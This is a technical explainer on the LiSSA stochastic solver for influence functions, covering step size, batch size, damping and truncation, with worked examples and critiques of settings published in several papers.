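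Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, proved that whenever η is below the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of A, each step multiplies the distance between the expected value of u and the solution by at most 1 − ηλ. In the example, this guarantees 1% accuracy after about 5,100 steps, twice as many as the flat direction needs, because the bound ignores that direction's curvature. They also constructed a case in which the expected value of u converges but the expected squared error of a run need not. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes LiSSA's inaccurate influence estimates to random sampling and proposes choosing the examples more carefully.

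### The original training algorithm

Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2017), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed LiSSA to train generalised linear models, in which the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through their dot product with the example's features. They assumed a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, as in regularised logistic regression. Koh and Liang worked from a version of the paper that was circulating in 2016.

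LiSSA estimates the inverse Hessian times the training gradient for each step of Newton's method. It first runs an ordinary gradient-based method until the parameters are near the optimum. Then, at each Newton step, it computes the exact gradient over all the data and uses it as g in the recursion. It runs S₁ independent recursions, each S₂ steps long, and samples the Hessian of one training example at every recursion step. Finally, it averages the S₁ results and subtracts the average from the parameters.

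The "linear time" in the title comes from the form of the Hessian. For one example with feature vector v, the Hessian of the loss is c·vvᵀ for some scalar c, so its product with u is c·v(vᵀu). Computing this product takes only a dot product and a rescaling of v, and it can skip features that are zero, as most are in text data.

Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan also considered sampling terms of the series directly instead of using the recursion. The two estimators had similar theoretical guarantees, but the recursive one worked better in their experiments.

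The two parameters control different errors. The depth S₂ controls the missing tail of the series. Suppose the loss is scaled so that the largest curvature of any single example is 1, and let κ be the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian. (This κ is at least as large as the ordinary condition number, because a single example can have more curvature than the average.) The missing terms then add up to at most

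κ(1 − 1/κ)^S₂ ≤ κ · exp(−S₂/κ)

and a depth of 2κ ln(4κ) brings this below 1/16, which is small enough for the proof. For κ = 500, the depth is about 7,600. The three-curvature example needed only 2,560 steps because 1% is a much looser target: the inverse here can be as large as 500, so an error of 1/16 is about 0.01% of it.

The number of averaged runs, S₁, controls the noise. The proof requires S₁ to be of order κ² times a logarithmic factor, with κ now defined even more pessimistically, using the smallest curvature of any single example. A single estimate of the inverse can be as large as κ, and averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of runs, so bringing the error down to a constant takes about κ² runs. For κ = 500, that means at least 250,000 runs of 7,600 steps each, or almost two billion HVPs for one Newton step, before constants and logarithmic factors.

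In practice, Agarwal and colleagues found that a small constant number of runs was enough, and often a single run. They trained logistic regressions on four datasets, which ranged from 8,124 mushrooms with 112 features to 72,309 documents with 20,958 features. With S₁ = 1 and a depth of about κ ln κ, LiSSA performed well against SVRG and SAGA, two fast stochastic gradient methods. It did worse when κ was large, where accelerated gradient methods overtook it. Agarwal and colleagues called their κ² bound pessimistic and conjectured, without proof, that a constant number of runs is enough.

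This finding may not carry over to influence scores, because an influence computation lacks two advantages that training has. As with subsampled CG, a training loop can correct a bad solve at the next step, and LiSSA's noise also shrinks with the gradient as training converges.

### From training to influence scores

Koh and Liang kept the recursion, the sampling and the averaging over several runs. They dropped the training loop, since the model is already trained, and solved a single linear system with the query gradient in place of the training gradient.

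Koh and Liang also replaced the special formula for generalised linear models with Pearlmutter's HVP, which works for any twice-differentiable loss. This change made LiSSA usable on neural networks, but it also took the method outside the setting of the original proofs, which assume a convex loss. For non-convex models, they suggested sampling a mini-batch at each step instead of a single example to make the recursion more stable.

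The scale was harder to carry over. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they assumed that no training example has a curvature above 1, and noted that scaling down the loss can always make this true. For a linear model with bounded inputs, one can work out a safe scale in advance. For other models, they tuned the scale as a hyperparameter until the series converged.

When Koh and Liang repeated their leave-one-out test on MNIST with LiSSA in place of CG, they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each, with one training image per step. The predicted changes in loss were again close to the actual ones. All ten runs together took 50,000 single-image HVPs, fewer than the 55,000 in a single CG step, so some training images were never used. If they sampled with replacement, the draws would have covered only about 33,000 different images.

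More surprisingly, one run of 5,000 steps also identified the most influential images, although the scores were noisier. This agrees with what Agarwal and colleagues had seen in training, and it suggests that finding the top examples requires less accuracy than predicting the size of their effects. But the conditions were favourable, because the model was convex, the penalty on large weights kept the smallest eigenvalues away from zero, and noise is least likely to hide the images with the largest scores. Koh and Liang used CG for the leave-one-out test on their convolutional network, so that result is not evidence that LiSSA is accurate on neural networks.

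### The procedure in full

In the influence literature, "LiSSA" now usually means only this inner solver. It takes five settings: the step size η, the damping λ, the number of steps T, the batch size B and the number of repeats R.

```
total ← 0
repeat R times:
    u ← 0
    repeat T times:
        draw B training examples at random, with replacement
        h ← (average Hessian of the loss over the batch) × u
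        u ← u − η(h + λu − g)
    total ← total + u
return total / R
```

The line that computes h performs a single HVP on the batch, using either the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The program stores four vectors the size of the model (g, u, h and the total) and computes R × T × B single-example HVPs. Drawing with replacement, as in the pseudocode published by Wang and colleagues, keeps the batches independent. Public implementations often start from u = g instead of zero, but this makes little difference after many steps because the effect of the starting point gradually shrinks. In the three-curvature example, starting from g saves 11 steps out of about 2,560.

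Averaging R independent runs divides the variance by R but does not reduce the error from truncating the series. Splitting the example's 2,560 steps into ten runs of 256 gives each run an expected flat entry of about 18.5, and averaging the ten runs only estimates that value more precisely. When Koh and Liang reduced R from 10 to 1, they kept all 5,000 steps, so the scores became noisier but the truncation error did not grow. Wang and colleagues use R = 1 in all their experiments, which makes LiSSA a stochastic version of the Neumann recursion.

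### The missing factor of η

Many papers write the recursion in its s form, adding g at each step instead of ηg. That version converges to (1/η)A⁻¹g, so the result needs a final multiplication by η. Grosse and colleagues state this step explicitly. It is easy to overlook in other papers, because the published formulas differ:

- Zhu and Cangelosi give the same recursion and the same limit, and describe the result as an accurate surrogate for the inverse product. This is true only up to the factor 1/η.
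- Klochkov and Liu also add g unscaled, and later switch to the scaled version with the remark that the two are equivalent "with appropriate scaling".
- Fisher and colleagues scale the gradient at every step, and *IF-CPS* (2026), which applies influence functions to control systems, scales it inside the series. Neither version needs a correction at the end.
- *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) has no scale at all. Its formula is correct if the largest eigenvalue of H + λI is at most 1.

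The confusion probably comes from the idea of scaling down the loss. If the query is a test loss, multiplying every loss by η turns H into ηH and g into ηg, and the two factors cancel in H⁻¹g. If a program scales the HVP but not g, the factors don't cancel. With η = 0.09, the flat entry in the example would be 556 instead of 50.

For a single query, this mistake multiplies every training example's score by the same positive number, so the ranking and the LDS stay the same. The mistake matters when someone compares predicted changes with actual ones, or scores from runs with different values of η. With η = 0.0001, the program would overstate every effect by a factor of 10,000.

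The position of the damping term can cause a more serious error, because it does change the ranking. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) computes influence scores for a traffic-forecasting network with about 10.5 million parameters. It divides H by its largest eigenvalue ρ and only then adds a damping constant d, so the recursion solves

(H/ρ + dI)s = g, and therefore s = ρ(H + dρI)⁻¹g

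The paper divides the final score by ρ and notes that the effective damping is dρ. With its setting of d = 0.05, this is a twentieth of the largest eigenvalue. In the three-curvature example, the same setting would raise the damping from 0.01 to 0.5 and reduce the exact flat entry from 50 to about 2. The flat entry would still be the largest, but it would be about 20 times the steep entry instead of 500 times. This could easily change the order of training examples whose gradients mix the two directions.

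Many programs take the reciprocal of η as a parameter called the scale. Darkon, a TensorFlow library for computing influence scores, divides the HVP by a default scale of 10,000 and has a default damping of 0.01. If a program with these two values adds the damping after the division, the damping applied to H itself is 100. Damping values from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking whether each applies to H or to the scaled matrix.

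### Equivalence with stochastic gradient descent

LiSSA began as a way to sum a series, but it is also stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic q(u) = ½uᵀAu − gᵀu. The proof takes a few lines. Replacing A with the batch matrix Aₜ gives a noisy version of q, whose gradient at uₜ₋₁ is Aₜuₜ₋₁ − g. One step of gradient descent with step size η is therefore

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η(Aₜuₜ₋₁ − g) = ηg + (I − ηAₜ)uₜ₋₁

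Multiplying the LiSSA recursion by η gives

ηsₜ = ηg + (I − ηAₜ)ηsₜ₋₁

If u₀ = ηs₀ and both methods draw the same batches, then uₜ = ηsₜ at every step by induction, so the two updates are equivalent. Fisher and colleagues prove the equivalence this way for the scaled recursion, with both methods starting from the same vector.

Agarwal and colleagues had noticed the connection, but they called their method a partial stochastic gradient descent because it samples only the Hessian and computes g exactly. They considered the exact gradient essential to their training algorithm's fast convergence. An influence solve also has an exact g, since g is the gradient of a single query and takes only one backward pass to compute.

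Even with an exact g, some noise remains. At the solution u*, the exact gradient of q is zero, but the batch gradient is Aₜu* − g = (Aₜ − A)u*, which is zero only if the batch curvature matches the exact curvature along u*. This noise is largest when u* is large, which happens when the query gradient has a substantial component in flat directions. With a constant step size, u therefore keeps moving around the solution however long the run lasts. A smaller η reduces this movement but slows convergence along the flat directions, while a larger batch reduces it but requires more computation per step.

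## Choosing the scale, batch size and number of steps

The step size η, the batch size B and the number of steps T determine whether a LiSSA run converges and how long it takes. Damping also affects both, but it changes the solution too. Koh and Liang found a workable scale by trial and error. Klochkov and Liu later showed how to derive all three settings from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues).

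### The step size

Write μ₁ for the largest eigenvalue of H. With the exact matrix, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with curvature μ by 1 − η(μ + λ). The recursion converges if all these factors lie between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/(μ₁ + λ) when H has no negative eigenvalues. The condition that Wang and colleagues give is stricter:

η < 1/(μ₁ + λ)

This keeps every factor positive and leaves a factor of two in reserve, which is useful because μ₁ is usually an estimate.

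In the three-curvature example, the two limits are 0.1998 and 0.0999. At η = 0.21, just above the higher limit, the steep factor is −1.10. The steep entry of u should be 0.1, but it is off by 13 after 50 steps and by about 1,670 after 100. After about 940 steps, it exceeds the range of single-precision numbers. The failure is therefore obvious in a long run but easy to miss after 50 steps, because the wrong numbers still look ordinary.

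A step size that is too small is harder to notice. With η = 0.0009, a hundredth of the value used so far, 2,560 steps give u = (0.10, 0.89, 2.25) instead of (0.10, 0.99, 50). The run doesn't diverge, and u changes so little from one step to the next that it seems to have converged. Doubling the number of steps reveals the problem, because the flat entry almost doubles, to 4.4. If ηT(μ₁ + λ) is far below 1, u is approximately ηTg, so the scores are gradient dot products multiplied by a constant and the Hessian has no effect on the ranking.

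The Darkon library's default scale of 10,000 corresponds to a step size of η = 0.0001, which is safe for any network with μ₁ + λ below 10,000. But if μ₁ + λ is 275, the run needs about 36 times as many steps as it would at the largest safe step size.

### When single runs explode

The condition on η guarantees that the expected value of u converges, but not that any particular run does. For example, if one training example in ten has a curvature of 100 along some direction and the others have zero, the average curvature is 10. With no damping, η = 0.09 and one example drawn per step, each step has a 90% chance of leaving the error in that direction unchanged and a 10% chance of multiplying it by 1 − 0.09 × 100 = −8.

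The expected error behaves very well, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, so each step shrinks it tenfold. But the expected squared error is multiplied by

0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × (−8)² = 7.3

at every step. A run that has drawn the strong example k times has an error of (−8)ᵏ times its starting value. Runs with an even k have a large positive error and runs with an odd k a large negative one, and these nearly cancel in the average. After ten steps, the expected error is a ten-billionth of the starting error, while the typical size of the error, measured by its root mean square, is about 20,700 times the starting error.

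Averaging many runs is no help in practice. To bring the random error of the average down to 1% of the starting error after those ten steps, one would need over four trillion runs. The averaging has to take place inside each step, before the error is multiplied. A batch of B examples has the same average curvature but a variance B times smaller, and the expected squared error is then multiplied by

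0.1² + 7.29/B

This is 1.05 for B = 7 and 0.92 for B = 8. Eight runs with one example per step therefore diverge, while one run with eight examples per step converges using the same total number of HVPs.

One can also reduce η to 0.01, the reciprocal of the largest curvature of any single example. No draw can then enlarge the error, and the expected squared error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step even with B = 1. Agarwal et al. and Koh and Liang achieve the same effect by limiting the curvature of each example to 1. Fisher et al. also write LiSSA with one example per step, so their version has no batch size to choose.

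The smaller step size slows progress in flat directions. In the three-curvature example, the flat direction takes about 23,000 steps to reach 1% accuracy at η = 0.01 with one example per step. At η = 0.09 with eight examples per step, it takes 2,560 steps, or about 20,500 single-example HVPs. The total work is similar, but a GPU processes eight examples in parallel much faster than one after another.

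### The convergence theorem

Klochkov and Liu's theorem extends this calculation to all directions at once. Let u* be the exact solution and eₜ = uₜ − u* the error after t steps. Subtracting u* from both sides of the recursion gives

eₜ = (I − ηAₜ)eₜ₋₁ + η(H − Hₜ)u*

The first term multiplies the existing error by a random matrix, as in the one-direction example. The second is the noise that keeps u moving around the solution. Whether the existing error grows or shrinks depends on the average square of the random matrix:

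E[(I − ηAₜ)²] = (I − ηA)² + η²(E[Hₜ²] − H²)

The last part is the price of sampling, and it disappears when every batch has the same Hessian. If all eigenvalues of this average are at most 1 − δ, for some δ between 0 and 1, then a run that starts from zero satisfies

E‖eₜ‖² ≤ c(1 − δ)ᵗ‖u*‖² + (η²/δ) · E‖(Hₜ − H)u*‖²

where c is a small constant. The first term is the convergence error, which more steps reduce, and the second is the sampling error, which they don't.

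Nobody can check the condition on δ directly for a large network, because it involves the average square of a matrix that is too large to form. Klochkov and Liu replace it with an assumption about the sampling noise:

E[Hₜ²] − H² ⪯ (C/B) · Tr(H) · H

The symbol ⪯ means the left side is no larger than the right in any direction, and C is a constant. They expect the assumption to hold only for the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, so H stands for G from here on.

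The trace comes from the lengths of the gradients. For a classifier, G is the average of vvᵀ, where v is the gradient of the loss on an example whose label is drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The square of vvᵀ is ‖v‖²vvᵀ, and the average of ‖v‖² is Tr(G). If a gradient's length doesn't depend on its direction, the average square is roughly Tr(G) · G. Averaging vvᵀ over B independent examples before squaring divides the excess over G² by B.

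The constant C grows when a few examples have much longer gradients than the rest. In the one-direction example, the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both 10, but a tenth of the examples contribute all the curvature, and C is 9.

For language models, B counts tokens (the units of text that the model predicts), and tokens from the same passage are not independent draws. Klochkov and Liu therefore also assume that the tokens' gradients are nearly orthogonal, apart from a limited number of related words. Highly repetitive text would presumably break this assumption and need a larger batch.

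They also tested the noise assumption on three networks by comparing the traces of its two sides, using HVPs with 1,000 random vectors for each of four batch sizes. Comparing traces averages over all directions, so it could miss a violation along a few steep ones, where it would do the most harm.

### Rules for the batch size and the number of steps

Suppose η takes its largest allowed value, 1/(μ₁ + λ). Under the noise assumption, one step multiplies the expected squared error along a direction with curvature μ by at most

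(1 − η(μ + λ))² + η² · (C/B) · Tr(H) · μ

As a function of μ, this is a parabola that opens upwards, so its largest value lies at one end of the range. At the flat end, μ = 0, it equals (1 − ηλ)². At the steep end, μ = μ₁, the first term vanishes and only the noise is left. The noise there is no larger than (1 − ηλ)² if

B ≥ C · Tr(H)/μ₁

With a batch of at least this size, the guaranteed rate of convergence is the same as for the exact matrix, and 1 − δ = (1 − ηλ)². With a smaller batch, errors in the steepest direction can grow, even though the exact recursion would remove them in one step.

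The ratio Tr(H)/μ₁ measures how widely the curvature is spread. It is 1 if one direction has all the curvature and equals the number of parameters if every direction is equally curved. A small batch can therefore be enough for a network with a few dominant directions.

The rule is close to the best possible for some problems. The case that Klochkov and Liu constructed, in which the average converges but single runs need not, is a logistic regression with coin-flip labels. Each feature is a fixed number with a random sign. Every example then has a curvature of Tr(H) along its own feature vector, which can be many times μ₁. At the step size above, the expected squared error fails to converge whenever

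B ≤ (μ₁/(μ₁ + λ))² · Tr(H)/μ₁

Here C = 1, so when λ is much smaller than μ₁, the batch size that fails and the one guaranteed to work are nearly equal.

The slowest-shrinking component of the convergence error is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it falls by a factor of e about every 1/(ηλ) steps. The number of steps T is therefore of order 1/(ηλ). Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, or 4.6(μ₁ + λ)/λ at the largest step size.

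Multiplying the recommended batch size by the recommended number of steps gives the total number of single-example HVPs. When the damping λ is much smaller than the largest eigenvalue μ₁, μ₁ cancels and the total is about 4.6 · C · Tr(H)/λ. Halving both η and the batch size leaves this total unchanged.

The minimum batch only prevents divergence. Under the noise assumption, the sampling error is at most about

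η · C · Tr(H)/(2λB) · u*ᵀHu*

If a query's gradient lies along one direction with curvature μ, and the batch size is k times the minimum, the bound on the squared error at the largest step size is μ/(2λk) times the squared length of the solution. When μ = λ, this allows an error of about 70% of the solution's length at k = 1 and 10% at k = 50.

These figures are pessimistic because the bound treats all noise as decaying at the slowest rate, while noise in steep directions decays much faster. Still, accuracy can require a much larger batch than convergence does. Once B exceeds the minimum, averaging R runs becomes useful again. It divides the random part of the squared error by R, the same factor by which a batch R times larger reduces the bound.

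### Estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue

We can estimate both statistics without forming the Hessian. For the trace, we draw a random vector v whose p entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/p, and compute vᵀHv. In the eigenvector basis of H, vᵀHv is the sum of the eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square of the corresponding entry of v. Each square averages 1/p, so the expected value of vᵀHv is Tr(H)/p.

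This estimate takes especially little compute with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. Since vᵀGv is the average of (Jv)ᵀH_ŷ(Jv), one needs only Jv, the rate at which the network's outputs change in the direction v. Klochkov and Liu approximated Jv by evaluating the outputs at θ̂ + 0.01v and θ̂ − 0.01v, subtracting, and multiplying by 50, which takes two forward passes and no backpropagation. They averaged 1,600 such estimates of vᵀGv for each network.

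To estimate the largest eigenvalue, one can compress the Hessian H into a small matrix, which is called sketching. Let Φ be a matrix with d rows and p columns whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The matrix ΦHΦᵀ is only d × d, so a standard program can find its eigenvalues. To build it, one computes the HVP of each row of Φ and multiplies each result by Φ.

The many small eigenvalues of H raise the eigenvalues of the sketch by about Tr(H)/d, and Klochkov and Liu subtract this amount. The remaining error is at most a multiple of ‖H‖_F/√d, where ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. They suggest d = 5,000.

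Storing Φ would take as much memory as 5,000 copies of the model, so their program regenerates its entries from a random seed whenever it needs them. Generating the entries and multiplying by them is also slow, and for d = 50, a single multiplication by Φ can take as long as computing a gradient. To save time, they sketch each layer separately and join the results. For a network with 100 layers, this produces a 5,000-dimensional sketch in little more time than a 50-dimensional one would take.

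Even so, the sketch takes far more computation than the solve it is meant to configure. For the image classifiers, each HVP used a batch of 5,000 images, so 5,000 HVPs required 25 million single-image products. A LiSSA run with 250 steps and a batch of 100 requires 25,000. The estimate can be reused for every query on the same model, so the sketch is worthwhile for thousands of queries but hardly for ten.

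If only μ₁ is needed, power iteration takes less compute. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H and rescales it until it points along the direction of highest curvature. About twenty HVPs often give a usable estimate. With exact products, the estimate approaches μ₁ from below, so η should keep some margin. Running power iteration on one fixed small batch biases the estimate upward instead. The largest eigenvalue of a batch Hessian is on average at least as large as that of the full Hessian, because the batch's direction of highest curvature depends partly on which examples it happens to contain.

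### Values for five networks

Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue for two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on ImageNet, and for three language models on the web-text collection OpenWebText2. The last two columns below show the values the rules give for λ = 5, the damping Klochkov and Liu used in an experiment with OPT 1.3B.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Limit on η | Steps to 1% |
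|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.0036 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.0021 | 440 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.0013 | 720 |
| Llama 7B | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0006 | 1,480 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 5,160 |

For OPT, μ₁ + λ is 785, so η must be below 1/785, or about 0.0013. At that limit, each step multiplies the error in the flattest directions by 1 − 5/785, and 720 steps reduce it to 1% of its initial value.

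The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of 3.5 in both η and T, so a model's size is a poor guide to its settings. The damping matters at least as much. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their small convolutional network, reaching the guarantee for OPT would take about 360,000 steps. Klochkov and Liu conclude that LiSSA can be feasible for large models if the damping is large enough. That does not establish whether the scores at that damping are the ones a user wants.

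The paper's recommended batch sizes are small. For all three language models, the minimum batch is shorter than a typical context (the text a model reads at once), so one sequence per step is enough to prevent divergence. For ResNet-18, the paper recommends 100 images. For ResNet-50, it lists 5, but its own rule gives about 87. The 5 is probably a misprint, so 87 is the safer choice for anyone copying the settings.

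That discrepancy may also help explain one of their results. When they ran LiSSA for 25 training images on ResNet-50 with the tabulated settings, one run overflowed, and they attributed this to the image's large gradient. But the recursion is linear in g, so a gradient ten times as long only makes u ten times as long at every step. A large gradient can make a diverging run overflow sooner, but it can't cause the divergence. If the batch size really was 5, sampling noise could have caused it.

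The published Frobenius norm for ResNet-18 conflicts with the recommended batch size. Because no eigenvalue exceeds μ₁, the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, can be at most μ₁ · Tr(H). Klochkov and Liu report a Frobenius norm of 25,500. With μ₁ = 270, the trace would have to be at least 2.4 million and the minimum batch at least about 8,900 images. Their recommendation of 100 images implies a trace of at most 27,000, so these figures can't all be right. The Frobenius norm is the most likely error, because LiSSA converged on this network with a batch of 100 and probably wouldn't have if it needed 8,900. The language models' figures don't conflict in this way. Their norms imply minimum batches of at least 14 tokens for OPT, 5 for Llama and 20 for Mistral.

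The OPT experiment also has an inconsistency. Its printed step size is 0.003, with 1,000 steps and batches of four 512-token sequences. With an eigenvalue of 780, the factor for the steepest direction would be 1 − 0.003 × 785 = −1.36, and the run would overflow after about 300 steps. Yet Klochkov and Liu obtained sensible similarities between sentences, so either the step size is a misprint or the eigenvalue was really below about 660. If the step size was 0.0003, the run was far from complete, with 22% of the starting error remaining in the flattest directions.

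### Batch sizes of 10, 100 and 200

Klochkov and Liu tested the batch-size rule on ResNet-18 by running LiSSA for 1,000 steps with batches of 10, 100 and 200 images. For batches of 10, they averaged the results of ten independent runs, so that the total number of images per step matched the batch of 100. At various points during the runs, they computed influence scores for 500 test images and measured how the correlation between the scores approached 1.

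The correlation rose faster with batches of 100 or 200 images than with batches of 10, despite the averaging. For the same number of HVPs, one run with a large enough batch was therefore better than ten runs with batches that were too small, as expected from the one-direction example.

However, the small batch did less harm on ResNet-18 than the theory allows. In the constructed logistic regression, a batch a tenth of the minimum size makes the expected squared error grow almost tenfold per step, and a run would overflow within a few dozen steps. On ResNet-18, the run with the small batch only converged more slowly. The noise assumption describes a worst case, and real networks may tolerate somewhat smaller batches. The test covered only one network, though, and it measured whether the scores had settled, which doesn't guarantee that they were accurate.

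### Tuning by hand

Most users have chosen these settings by trial and error. Wang and colleagues say this is difficult because the curvatures vary and the batches are random. A poor result could come from too large a step, too few steps or too small a batch, and the scores alone don't show which.

*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) provides some direct evidence of sensitivity to the scale. Lev and Wilson ran LiSSA with two matrices, the ordinary Hessian and a form of the Fisher information matrix that equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian for their losses. The code for the two versions differed only in the matrix-vector product.

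In one experiment, Lev and Wilson trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the Adult (personal incomes), Insurance (medical expenses) and Crime (crime rates) datasets. They estimated each training example's influence on a measure of unfairness, then removed the estimated effect of the harmful examples from the model. Each solve used 2,000 steps and three repeats, with a step size of 1/500 for Adult and 1/2,000 for the other two. They tuned these step sizes by hand so that both matrices gave good results.

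With those settings, both the Hessian and Gauss-Newton versions made the models fairer without much loss of performance. When Lev and Wilson repeated the experiment with a smaller step size, the Gauss-Newton version still worked, but the Hessian version no longer reliably improved fairness, and performance sometimes fell severely.

A smaller step size is supposed to be safer, so this result is unexpected. The fixed number of steps may partly explain it. After 2,000 steps at η = 1/500, only directions with a damped curvature above about 1.2 have come within 1% of their solution. At η = 1/2,000, the threshold is about 4.6. Changing η while keeping T fixed therefore changes which directions contribute fully to the scores, and a value of η chosen for its good results may work partly for this reason. But slow convergence can't fully explain the result, because the Gauss-Newton version ran for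 the same number of steps and did not fail.

A second experiment suggests that the problem lies in the Hessian itself. Lev and Wilson widened the hidden layer to 30,000 units, reduced the penalty on large weights to 10⁻⁸, and used influence estimates to predict the test loss without retraining. The Hessian version gave invalid predictions at η = 1/500. Reducing η to 1/750 didn't fix this, although the Gauss-Newton estimate improved. If the only problem had been a step size slightly above the limit, the reduction should have helped. A direction with negative damped curvature would produce this behavior, because 1 − η(μ + λ) is then greater than 1 for every positive η, and a smaller step only delays the divergence.

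These experiments evaluate the scores by their effect on fairness or on a predicted loss, so they can show that a setting failed, but they don't measure the error in u. A more direct check is to change one setting at a time on a few queries and compare the scores. If doubling T changes them substantially, the run was too short. If they differ substantially between two runs with different random seeds, the batch is too small or R is too low. If u grows faster and faster, the likely causes are an η that is too large, a batch below the minimum size, or negative curvature. A smaller η fixes the first two, and a larger batch at the same η fixes only the second.

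## Damping and early stopping

The number of steps LiSSA needs is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the easiest way to shorten a run is to raise the damping λ. But λ is also part of the equation being solved, (H + λI)u = g, so raising it changes the scores. Stopping a run before it converges changes the scores in almost the same way as raising λ, so the effective damping can be much larger than the value the user set.

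### What damping changes

Damping makes the matrix invertible, lowers its condition number and changes the question that the score answers. Invertibility takes almost no damping. If H has zero eigenvalues but no negative ones, any λ above zero is enough. (With negative eigenvalues, λ must outweigh the most negative one.)

The exact value of λ also matters little along directions with no curvature. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider the empirical Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian that averages vvᵀ over the training gradients v. If this matrix has zero curvature along some direction, no training gradient has a component there. If the query gradient has one, the solver multiplies it by 1/λ, which can make u very large but doesn't change its dot products with the training gradients.

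The condition number of the damped Hessian H + λI is κ = (μ₁ + λ)/(μₚ + λ), where μ₁ and μₚ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. Damping reduces κ appreciably only once λ is comparable to μₚ, and a λ that large also reduces the weight of the flattest directions in the influence estimate.

Grosse and colleagues describe the proximal Bregman response function as penalising distance in both function space and weight space. Along an eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton Hessian with curvature μ, moving the parameters a small distance s adds about ½μs² to the penalty on changed predictions and ½λs² to the penalty on changed parameters, where λ is the damping. The two penalties are equally strong where μ = λ. In steeper directions, the penalty on changed predictions is the stronger constraint, while in flat directions only the damping holds the parameters in place.

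### A filter on curvature

In the eigenvector basis, write gⱼ and vⱼ for the components of the query gradient and a training gradient. The score, up to sign and scale, is

gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹v = Σ gⱼvⱼ / (μⱼ + λ)

This is the dot product of the two gradients with each direction j weighted by 1/(μⱼ + λ). The table below shows how the weights depend on λ in the example with curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.01. Its last column gives the number of exact Neumann steps needed to bring the entry for curvature 0.01 within 1% of its damped value at η = 1/(μ₁ + λ).

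| λ | Steep weight | Middle weight | Flat weight | κ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 50 | 500 | 2,303 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.909 | 9.09 | 92 | 421 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 10.9 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 1.1 | 2 |

At λ = 100, the weights are all within about 10% of each other, and the score is roughly the dot product divided by 100. The Hessian has no effect on the ranking in the limit of large λ.

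In every row, the flat weight divided by the steep weight equals the condition number, because both equal (μ₁ + λ)/(μₚ + λ). An influence score differs from a dot product only in its unequal weights, which also make the system slow to solve. Damping that speeds up the solve therefore also brings the influence score closer to a dot product.

Klochkov and Liu multiply the weights by λ, which gives λ/(μ + λ) and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rescaled weight is close to 0 for directions whose curvature μ is much larger than λ, and close to 1 where μ is much smaller. Klochkov and Liu therefore describe the damped inverse as removing the steep directions from the gradient, which is its effect compared with a dot product. It is equally correct to say that damping suppresses the flat directions, because they get much less weight than they would under the undamped inverse.

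The effective dimension, the sum of μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) over all directions, is roughly the number of directions that the inverse alters. A direction with μⱼ much larger than λ adds about 1, one with μⱼ = λ adds a half, and one with μⱼ much smaller than λ adds almost nothing. In the example, the effective dimension is 2.49 at λ = 0.01 and 1.42 at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues proved that if the gradients have no component in zero-curvature directions, random projection can compress them to a size proportional to the effective dimension, plus a logarithmic term, and still approximate the damped scores. So strong damping makes influence easier to approximate by projection as well as by iteration.

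### Truncation as extra damping

Write A = H + λI again. Starting from zero with the exact matrix, T steps of the recursion add up the first T terms of the Neumann series. The cancellation that proves the full series also gives their sum:

u_T = A⁻¹[I − (I − ηA)^T]g

and the weight on a direction with curvature μ is

[1 − (1 − η(μ + λ))^T] / (μ + λ)

For steep directions, the bracket is close to 1 and the weight is 1/(μ + λ), as it should be. But if ηT(μ + λ) is much smaller than 1, the weight is close to ηT, whatever the curvature. A damping of 1/(ηT) would impose the same ceiling, which is why Wang and colleagues approximate the truncated series by

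u_T ≈ [H + (λ + 1/(ηT))I]⁻¹g

The derivation replaces (1 − x)^T with e^(−xT), where x = η(μ + λ). With a = xT, the weight becomes ηT(1 − e^(−a))/a, which the derivation then approximates by ηT/(1 + a). Both expressions approach ηT as a goes to 0 and fall off as ηT/a when a is large.

In the three-curvature example at η = 0.09 and λ = 0.01, the exact series and the approximation give these values for the flat entry, which should be 50:

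| Steps | Extra damping 1/(ηT) | Flat entry, series | Flat entry, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0111 | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| 2,560 | 0.0043 | 49.5 | 41.1 |

After 100 steps, the extra damping is 11 times the user's λ. The approximation always underestimates the weight, because e^a is at least 1 + a. In long runs, the true weight is at most about 30% higher, and the gap is widest near a = 1.8, where the run of 1,000 steps falls. Near the end of a run, the approximation overstates the truncation error, which shrinks exponentially while 1/(ηT) shrinks only in proportion to 1/T.

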